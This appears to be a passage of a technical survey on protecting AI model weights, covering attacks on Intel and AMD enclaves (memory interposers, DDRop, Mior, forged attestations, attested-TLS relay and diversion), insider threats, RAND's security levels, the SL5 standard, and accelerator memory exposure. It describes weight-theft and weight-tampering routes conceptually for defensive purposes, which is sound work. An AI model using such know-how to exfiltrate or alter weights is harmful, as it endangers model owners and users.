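The WireTap paper recommends that such networks require further permission before a new machine can join. Microsoft's CCF can already do this, because its members vote on each new replica. But the members need a way to check that the machine they are approving is the one its operator describes, since a forged attestation would look normal to them too. They also vote only on the service's own replicas. If a key service sends keys to many model-running enclaves, it would be impractical for people to vote on each one.

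### Memory that never changes

DDRop uses an interposer to drop some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old data and treats it as current. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to take control of the tables that determine which memory each protected virtual machine can access. The attack doesn't steal an attestation key.

The consequences depend on how the operator configures TDX. In its default mode, the researchers could switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, read its memory and then restore the original settings. A key service that refuses enclaves started in debug mode wouldn't detect this, because the machine started normally. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that each attempt to set the debug flag had a 50 percent chance of success.

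TDX also has a stronger mode that prevents an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine in this way. Even in that mode, the attacker can start a malicious virtual machine and replace the record of its code with the fingerprint of an approved program. The processor then signs a genuine attestation that contains the wrong fingerprint. The stronger mode could therefore protect the memory of a key service's replicas, but it wouldn't stop them from sending the key to a malicious program.

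The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to alter protected data on an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading it. This matters for replicated services because several avoid rollback by keeping recent state in memory instead of on disk. Engraft, for example, keeps its votes in memory and assumes that an intact enclave's memory is current. An attacker who could drop the right write might make a running replica forget a vote or a policy change, without a restart that would alert the other replicas. De Meulemeester and colleagues didn't test this on a replicated service, and finding the right write might be difficult. Signal's modified Raft is better prepared than most designs because its larger quorums tolerate a set number of replicas whose memory has been rolled back.

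### Forging attestations with software alone

Physically guarding the servers does not stop an attack that needs only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one such attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, the latest in a series from the same research project. A malicious host changes how data travels inside the processor while the machine is setting up its protections. The set-up appears to succeed but leaves critical memory protections switched off. The host can then read and change the memory of protected virtual machines or forge valid attestations.

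The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports another attack, Skyfall, which exposes data in the same kind of virtual machine but doesn't forge attestations. A cloud administrator with software control could use such flaws without visiting the data centre. Most of the replicated systems described so far assume that this administrator can't read an enclave's memory.

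*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone can extract the secret from which a chip from AMD's older EPYC Milan generation of server processors derives its attestation keys. AMD's processors derive a different key for each firmware version, so that an attestation shows whether the machine has the latest security fixes. Someone with the secret could presumably compute the key for any version, including one the machine had never installed, so an attestation would be little evidence that the machine is up to date.

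A key theft reported in March 2026 was less serious. A researcher affiliated with the security company Positive Technologies reported extracting an SGX-related key from an Intel Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) replied that the researcher had physical access to systems that lacked current fixes and recommended settings, and used flaws known since as early as 2017. Gemini Lake is a line of low-cost processors for personal computers, so a key service that accepts only current server hardware should be able to refuse it.

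### The chip makers' answer

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks on memory work, but they say their products were never meant to stop them. Intel said TEE.fail didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations, for the same reason. AMD gave a similar answer to the Battering RAM researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also said that some of its Xeon processors have an additional memory-encryption feature that can help, and urged customers to protect their machines physically.

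Nvidia's guidance for protected virtual machines also excludes physical attacks. One of Nvidia's modes for running several graphics processors together leaves the data passing between them unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that suitable recording equipment may be hard to get because the connection is proprietary. Chuang and colleagues' experience with cheap second-hand equipment is a reason not to rely on this difficulty for long.

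These exclusions fairly describe what the products do, and the companies published them before the attacks. But cloud customers often hear that enclaves protect their data even from the cloud provider, whose staff include people who can open the machines. Because of the exclusions, the hardware gives an owner of model weights no assurance against these staff, who are among the main insiders the owner is worried about. The data centre's own security has to protect against them instead.

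### How much a guarded data centre helps

An attacker must reach a machine to use an interposer on it, and cloud data centres have guards, locked racks and cameras. Sakurai therefore argues that machines in such tightly guarded places are more resistant to these attacks. The argument is strong when the attacker is an outsider. It also explains why much of the practical damage so far has involved blockchain networks, which often let anyone join with a machine at home.

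Guards protect only the machines inside the data centre, but an attacker can take an attestation key from any genuine machine of the right type. The attacker could buy a server, extract its key at leisure and send forged attestations to a key service in a well-guarded data centre. The service's physical security doesn't prevent this attack unless the service also checks which machine signed the attestation.

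It is harder to say how well guards protect against someone who works in the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, system administrators and contractors with access to the racks among the people who might install their device. They also mention tampering during delivery and governments that compel a provider to give them access. KU Leuven also names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and says Battering RAM leaves no trace.

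DDRop's design makes such an insider's job easier. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which someone might notice. De Meulemeester and colleagues say theirs runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. After that one visit, the attacker can do everything else remotely.

A technician would still need privileged access to the host's software. DDRop requires control of the host's hypervisor and start-up software, and Chuang and colleagues had to modify the operating system for TEE.fail. If a provider gives rack access and software administration to different employees, an attack on its machines would take two dishonest employees, or one and a stolen administrator account. To read a particular replica's memory, the technician would also have to find the right machine among thousands, but could steal an attestation key from any machine of the right type.

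None of the researchers tested whether they could get an interposer into a major provider's data centre, so there is no direct evidence of how often an insider would succeed. But cost and technical difficulty no longer offer much protection, so the owner has to rely on the provider's staff checks, cameras and division of duties, which the owner can't verify through attestation.

### Connections that end at the wrong machine

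A genuine attestation can mislead a client if it comes from a different machine than the one receiving the secret. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has studied this problem in *attested TLS*, a group of protocols that combine attestation with TLS encryption. These protocols are meant to assure a client that its encrypted connection ends inside an approved enclave.

Sardar describes two ways this can fail. In a *diversion attack*, an attacker redirects a connection from the intended enclave to one running the same code on a different machine. The attestation is correct, but it shows only which code is running, not which machine is running it. In a *relay attack*, the attacker gets a genuine enclave to produce an attestation and presents it on a connection the attacker controls. The client accepts the attestation and encrypts its secrets to the attacker instead of the enclave.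 In slides for an April conference talk, Sardar (2026) gives a decryption key as an example of such a secret.

Sardar and colleagues used formal analysis, which checks a mathematical description of a protocol against every action its model allows an attacker to take. They examined seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection and found that none prevented relay attacks, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The affected products include Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems. The relay problem is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software flaws and is rated high severity.

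This result is probably less serious for key release than it sounds. The weakest method in Sardar's slides puts only a random value in the attestation, so an attacker can pass that value on to a genuine enclave. Another method puts the enclave's public key in the attestation. Sardar objects that this offers no protection if someone else has the matching private key, for example because a person or program outside the enclave supplied it.

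Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design and the Weight Custody Manifest both encrypt the key service's reply with such a public key. An attacker who relays the messages can't read the reply, provided the enclave created the private key itself and nobody could extract it. The protection would fail if an interposer could read the private key from memory or if the attacker could forge the attestation.

Sakurai argues similarly that, under the stronger forms of attested TLS, a relay attack requires a leaked private key, and leaking the key requires physical access to the machine. The second claim sets aside flaws in the hardware and in the program inside the enclave. Sakurai excludes hardware flaws on the grounds that the client can detect known ones through attestation and has no defence against unknown ones. The EPYC Milan result may be a counterexample, because it involves a known flaw that attestation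 might not reveal.

Diversion is a simpler way to steal model weights because it requires no forgery. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker could start the approved program on their own server, let it receive the key and then read its memory with an interposer. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this as a general pattern, in which a client sends a secret to a receiver that its policy accepts but whose unencrypted data the attacker can read.

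The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on attested connections called SEAT. SC Media reports that the group is building formal verification into its standards. One IETF draft postpones attestation until the two sides have set up their encrypted connection, and Sakurai expects this to prevent relay attacks. SC Media's summary doesn't mention any changes by Meta or Edgeless. It also notes that customers would still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, even with better protocols.

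### Checking which machine is asking

Several groups now want attestation to show who owns a machine as well as what code it runs. Each server processor has a unique identifier, which Sakurai calls a Chip ID. In TEE Anchor, a cloud provider or other organization signs a certificate for the Chip ID of each machine it manages. A key service checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor has a certificate from an organization the service trusts. In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware.

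This would stop an attacker who bought a server and stole its attestation key, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the server's Chip ID, which no cloud provider has approved. It would also limit diversion to machines in approved buildings.

Others have proposed or built similar checks:

- AMD can issue a cloud provider with attestation keys that identify the provider, but this works only on AMD's processors and seems to be open only to cloud companies.
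- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner certify its machines, but they are specific to SGX and TDX.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared public register of machines and their locations. Adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly checks, such as a visit by members.

Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects have begun to adopt such checks since TEE.fail. The checks may not help at all against an insider in a data centre. If a technician steals the attestation key from an approved machine, the forged attestations carry an approved Chip ID, and the forger can use them anywhere. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out. Intel and AMD also exclude physical attacks, so neither the hardware nor the ownership check covers a dishonest technician.

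Ownership certificates also require the organization to trust one more person, the signer, who could approve a server kept at home, much as someone who can edit a key policy could approve a malicious program. The organization must also revoke the certificate of each machine it retires, because the machine is no longer guarded once someone sells it or takes it home.

### One machine or every machine of its type

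The number of replicas an attacker can affect depends on what the attack obtains. Reading one machine's memory exposes only the secrets stored there, which may be a single share of the key or, as on Secret Network, enough to recover the whole key.

Every key service that accepts a given type of hardware may accept attestations forged with a key stolen from one such machine, though the stolen key doesn't expose the memory of any other machine. The owner can limit this harm by accepting only listed processors, and the chip maker can end it by revoking the key once someone reports the theft. After the TEE.fail researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key, Intel updated its revocation lists to limit the impact. But a key service that checked an old copy of the list would still accept the fakes, and Intel might never learn that it should revoke a stolen key if the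 thief used it quietly.

The weakness in the memory encryption affects every machine with the same design, but an attacker would have to visit each machine to install an interposer. Spreading replicas across buildings and operators is therefore a real obstacle to taking over several of them. A flaw like the one in Mior requires no such visits, so an administrator who controls a provider's hosts might use it against every vulnerable AMD machine there, including all three replicas of a service like the one IOActive examined.

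Using several hardware types, as Signal did in SVR3, protects against a flaw that affects only one of them, but three of the four interposer attacks worked on both Intel and AMD. The two companies designed their processors separately, but both had the same two weaknesses, predictable encryption and no check for old data. Treating them as separate trust domains may protect an owner against software flaws such as Mior but not against a technician with an interposer.

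## The SL5 standard and the weights after the key is released

Intel, AMD and Nvidia leave protection against physical attacks to whoever guards the data centre. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes how to guard a data centre against the most capable governments. It also covers what happens to the weights after an enclave has received the key and decrypted them, which a key service can't control.

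### RAND's five security levels

The standard takes its name from the highest of five security levels that RAND (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one.

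| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and a log of who used them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Enclaves and four independent layers of security |
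| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and eight independent layers |

The levels reflect expert opinion, not tests, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that *confidential computing* (running programs in enclaves) was the right next step, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for production use.

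SL4 is the first level to call for confidential computing, and only "when available". RAND lists the same conditions for enclaves as Pattern Labs and Anthropic, such as audited code and a key that the enclave generates itself. SL4 also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines storing the weights. SL5 adds formal verification, a mathematical proof that important hardware components work as specified.

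SL5 also includes an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. This seems to conflict with some recovery methods in replicated systems, such as the one in Microsoft's CCF, where members can combine their shares after a disaster to rebuild the wrapping key. It is less clear whether the policy would allow replicas to pass the key to a replacement machine. An owner who followed the rule strictly would have to accept that losing the key meant losing every file it protected. RAND does say that security should come well ahead of availability at this level.

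RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that existing products and standard practices couldn't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. If that is still true, replicating the key service won't bring a model on a public cloud up to SL5.

### An isolated network instead of a cloud

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project, published version 0.1 of its standard online in May 2026, though the document is dated March. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

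The first version focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public knowledge.

The main defence is to keep the weights away from outside networks. All work on the model takes place on an "SL5 Network" with no external connections. Machines that directly handle the weights sit in more isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each in a single facility. Weight Enclaves can't connect to each other directly over a network, so staff must move large files between them on encrypted disks.

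Hardware also limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit is so low that copying the weights would take too long to be practical, even for a thief who got past every other defence. This works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that people legitimately need.

The arrangement suits a company that uses its model internally for AI research, a primary use case for the standard, but not one that sells access to its model over the internet, because the SL5 Network contains nothing the public can reach. Without external connections, the network also can't use a key service spread across three public clouds, like Signal's SVR3. The network can span several facilities, so replicas could run in different buildings, but a single organization would probably control all of them.

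### What the standard requires of accelerators

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host, intercepts data between chips or physically attacks the hardware. The weights must reach the accelerator encrypted. The accelerator then blocks the host from the relevant memory, decrypts the weights and computes. It encrypts the results before letting the host read them.

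The accelerator has to enforce these rules itself and store its keys in a separate component that the host can't read. Accelerators working together must verify one another directly and encrypt everything they exchange. They must also resist tampering and might wipe their data if they detect it.

Current products don't meet all of these requirements. The standard notes that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. An attacker who broke that enclave might therefore be able to reach the accelerator too.

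Chip makers have to include these protections before they finalize a chip's design, so under the standard, AI companies should start negotiating with them years ahead. The standard does not establish whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

Even an accelerator that runs only signed code could leak the weights. In what the standard calls a *composition attack*, a compromised host runs approved operations in a combination that reveals secret data. The standard suggests two possible solutions. One is to check that operations run in an approved order, as Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does. The other is for developers to merge small operations into larger ones and verify that these don't leak data, alone or in combination. The task force doesn't yet know whether such methods are practical for training and research.

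### Keys, insiders and buildings

The standard is less specific about key management. It emphasizes approval by two people for sensitive operations on the weights or their keys. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must be a custodian with the highest clearance. Companies can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person knows all of it, or by using software that waits for both approvals.

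The SL5 standard doesn't say where to keep the keys that decrypt stored weights, how many machines should hold them, or whether to replicate the service that releases them. It does require each network link between facilities to pass through at least two encryption devices from different companies, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. It has no such requirement for enclaves.

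The standard's rules on insiders go further than those of the key services described so far. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels and requires the closest monitoring for people in the most sensitive jobs. Only people with the highest clearance can enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. A technician who wanted to install an interposer would therefore have to recruit a second cleared person or avoid being noticed by one.

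These rules depend on good background checks, but private companies can't investigate people as thoroughly as governments can. The task force asks whether private vetting could ever be enough for SL5 or governments would have to help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme that would include personnel security as well as hardware, software and facilities.

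The buildings would follow parts of the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. They would have interlocking entry doors, intrusion alarms and, where safety rules permit, no windows. A spy might learn secrets from escaping radio signals, so shielded racks would cut the power of those signals by a factor of 10 billion over a wide range of frequencies.

The company's own security chief or site manager would certify each building. The task force also lists this as an open question, because self-certification may not provide much assurance.

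### How other guidance differs

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) is a draft that NIST published in May 2026 for companies that use ordinary cloud services. It describes a prototype in which a protected virtual machine passes an attestation check, receives the key to an encrypted AI model and uses the model to analyse sample health data.

Bartock and colleagues say only that this significantly reduces the risk from the provider's privileged software, provided that the machine has the latest fixes and attestation confirms its settings. This goal is more modest than SL5, but a company could pursue it with machines that cloud providers already rent out.

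A second NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), examines threats to the computers, storage and networks in AI data centres. It leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. Those three, along with chips, are the main concerns of the first SL5 draft. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, quotes the NIST draft's advice to use several layers of protection, including end-to-end encryption and sometimes physical isolation from other networks, which the SL5 Standard always requires.

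RAND's newer guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is less reliable on physical attacks than its 2024 report. It repeats a claim by Vaultody, which stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The interposer attacks disprove this for the Intel and AMD products the guide lists.

The experts consulted for Gekker and colleagues' July 2026 agenda put more emphasis on new hardware. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth among the field's priorities, four places below confidential computing. In 2024, RAND had recommended developing similar devices. The experts still describe the module as something to design and build, so owners can't yet rely on it in place of an enclave.

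The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards have important gaps for AI. They don't define weights or *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training, as critical data. AI companies can either treat their systems like a traditional data centre or invent their own rules. More standards may be coming. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

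### Where the decrypted weights go

Once an enclave has the key, the weights usually end up in an accelerator's own high-speed memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, explain that they stay there for as long as the model is running, because the accelerator reads them every time it generates output. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators have a confidential mode that protects some parts of this path better than others:

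| Where the weights are | Protection in current products | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor's memory | The processor encrypts the memory and attests to the code | Interposers and flaws in the code |
| Link to the accelerator | Confidential mode encrypts the data | Anyone recording the link if the mode is off |
| Accelerator's memory | Access controls keep other software out | Anyone who can read the memory directly, since the weights are unencrypted |
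| Links between accelerators | Some modes encrypt the data | Anyone recording the links in a mode without encryption |

The accelerator's memory is the most obvious gap. Confidential mode controls which programs can read it but doesn't encrypt it. According to Jain and colleagues, encrypting the memory would slow the accelerator too much. An attacker who could probe the hardware or bypass its built-in software might therefore be able to read the weights. This is probably harder than attaching an interposer to a server's main memory, because accelerator memory usually sits in the same package as the chip rather than in a removable module.

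Whether the links between accelerators are encrypted depends on the product and its settings. Jain and colleagues say that confidential mode encrypts links between accelerators in the same protected group. But Nvidia's Protected PCIe mode leaves them unencrypted, so an owner has to check which mode a machine is using before releasing the key. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin system offers encryption across a whole rack of machines. A model that spans several racks needs protection on all of them, because even one machine without an enclave leaves weights unprotected.

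Without these protections, an attacker may need only the raw data. AI software stores weights in large, orderly blocks and reads them in a predictable sequence, so an attacker can work out the model's structure. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research in which an observer exactly reconstructed a neural network from the traffic between a host and its accelerator. In other research, a machine that wasn't running the model copied data from accelerator memory without interrupting the model.

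CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues propose, makes stolen data harder to use by shuffling where the weights sit in memory. The model runs at almost its normal speed. The weights are still unencrypted, however, and an attacker who learned the layout could put them back in order. Jain and colleagues aim to make theft take more effort, not to keep the weights secret, and they intend CloakLM to be used alongside enclaves.

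Confidential mode slows a model's responses. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that puts the added delay at about 10 to 20 percent, so an answer that normally takes two seconds would take 2.2 to 2.4. They say that most companies run their models without confidential mode, partly for this reason. VentureBeat reports on a survey by an industry group and the research firm IDC, which found that 18 percent of organizations used confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were testing it. In the same survey, 84 percent had trouble validating attestations, which is a serious obstacle for a key service because it has to validate one every time it releases a key.

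AI companies also use AI chips from several manufacturers. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* notes that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, and that Google's AI chips did not support confidential computing when the article appeared. If a company runs the same model on a protected Nvidia chip and an unprotected chip, a thief can target the unprotected copy.

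### Changing the weights instead of stealing them

Someone who can reach accelerator memory might alter the weights instead of copying them. In October 2026, CNN reported on new research into this kind of attack, writing that hackers could make major AI models give faulty and dangerous answers by attacking the hardware they run on (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*).

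*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that the security company Eclypsium remotely changed a model's weights on an Nvidia platform. In one demonstration, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it told a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice.

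The report doesn't say whether Nvidia's confidential mode was on. Nvidia responded that strong memory-access protections can block this kind of attack, but the report doesn't specify which protections Nvidia meant. The demonstration therefore doesn't show whether confidential mode works. As reported, the attack also changed weights rather than stealing them. A key service couldn't have prevented the change, because the attack happens after the service has released the key to the right program.

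### Thefts that a key service can't prevent

#### A flaw in the program that runs the model

An attacker who finds a flaw in the program that runs the model may be able to copy the weights out of a genuine enclave. Even a program without an obvious flaw can expose the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that reads one weight at a time, which an attacker could run repeatedly until they had all of them.

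Limiting the program's output can make this much slower. RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of output a month for each approved researcher, and a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. At that rate, one researcher would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model.

But RAND warns that a thief might need only a compressed or partial copy, and advises owners to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of the whole. One dishonest researcher would then need about eight years to steal that much, while an attacker who took over all 50 accounts would need two months. Quotas like these therefore protect better against a single insider than against a widespread breach.

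Experts disagreed strongly about whether output limits are effective and how much they would interfere with legitimate work. A public service is especially hard to limit because its customers need large amounts of output. An attacker can also use those outputs to train a model that imitates the original, without obtaining the weights or the key.

#### A compromised build system

Attestation can't detect malicious code that an attacker added before the owner approved the program. For SL4, RAND requires software to meet Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for securing how developers build programs. At SL5, almost all software would have to come from the company itself or an extremely reliable supplier.

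The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires developers to test and sign all code before it enters a Weight Enclave, and bans interactive programming inside it. These rules should stop an employee from quickly writing a program to copy the weights. They protect less against someone who secretly changes the code before testing, because the company may sign the altered version.

The same problem exists in hardware. Under the standard, accelerators accept only built-in software signed by the manufacturer, so a host's administrator can't replace it. An attacker with the manufacturer's signing key presumably could. The standard also warns that someone who tampered with a chip during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

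#### Unencrypted copies from training and backups

Developers may have unencrypted copies of the weights long before a key service is involved. RAND warns that a thief needs only one poorly protected copy, even if security is excellent everywhere else. By 2024, at least one leading model had leaked irretrievably, and RAND thought a second case might qualify.

RAND's security levels set increasingly strict limits on copies of the weights. At SL2, employees can make copies for their work, but the company must prevent unauthorized copies or regularly search for them. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few central locations and lets no more than 20 people make full copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each copy. The SL5 Standard goes further by moving training into the Weight Enclave, which protects checkpoints from the start. A company that adopted the standard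 after training a model would still have to find and destroy older copies.

#### Encrypted copies kept for later

A thief can also steal the encrypted weights and wait for a chance to get the key. RAND calls for encryption with keys of at least 256 bits at SL2 and above, which are infeasible to guess with any known method.

The exchange that delivers the key may be easier to break. Key services often use public-key encryption to send the data key to an enclave, and a large quantum computer could break the most common kinds. A thief who had recorded the exchange could then recover the data key and decrypt the stolen file. The model might be outdated by then, but it could still be dangerous.

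The owner can make a stolen file useless by destroying every copy of its key. Replication makes this harder because each replica and backup may hold another copy. RAND's ban on retrieving keys at SL5 would help, but it would also make the owner more likely to lose the key by accident.

### What AI companies have said about their own keys

Published guidance reveals little about how leading AI companies store the keys to their own weights. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic comes closest, but it describes a design, not Anthropic's own systems. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* acknowledges contributions from security leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI, but doesn't describe either company's practices. Neither document mentions a company that divides control of a key among operators who distrust one another.

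This doesn't rule out such an arrangement. RAND notes that AI companies have security information they can't responsibly share, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about who holds its keys. But then outsiders can't judge whether the arrangement would withstand a dishonest administrator. The best public evidence about replicated custody therefore comes from systems built for other purposes, such as Signal's.
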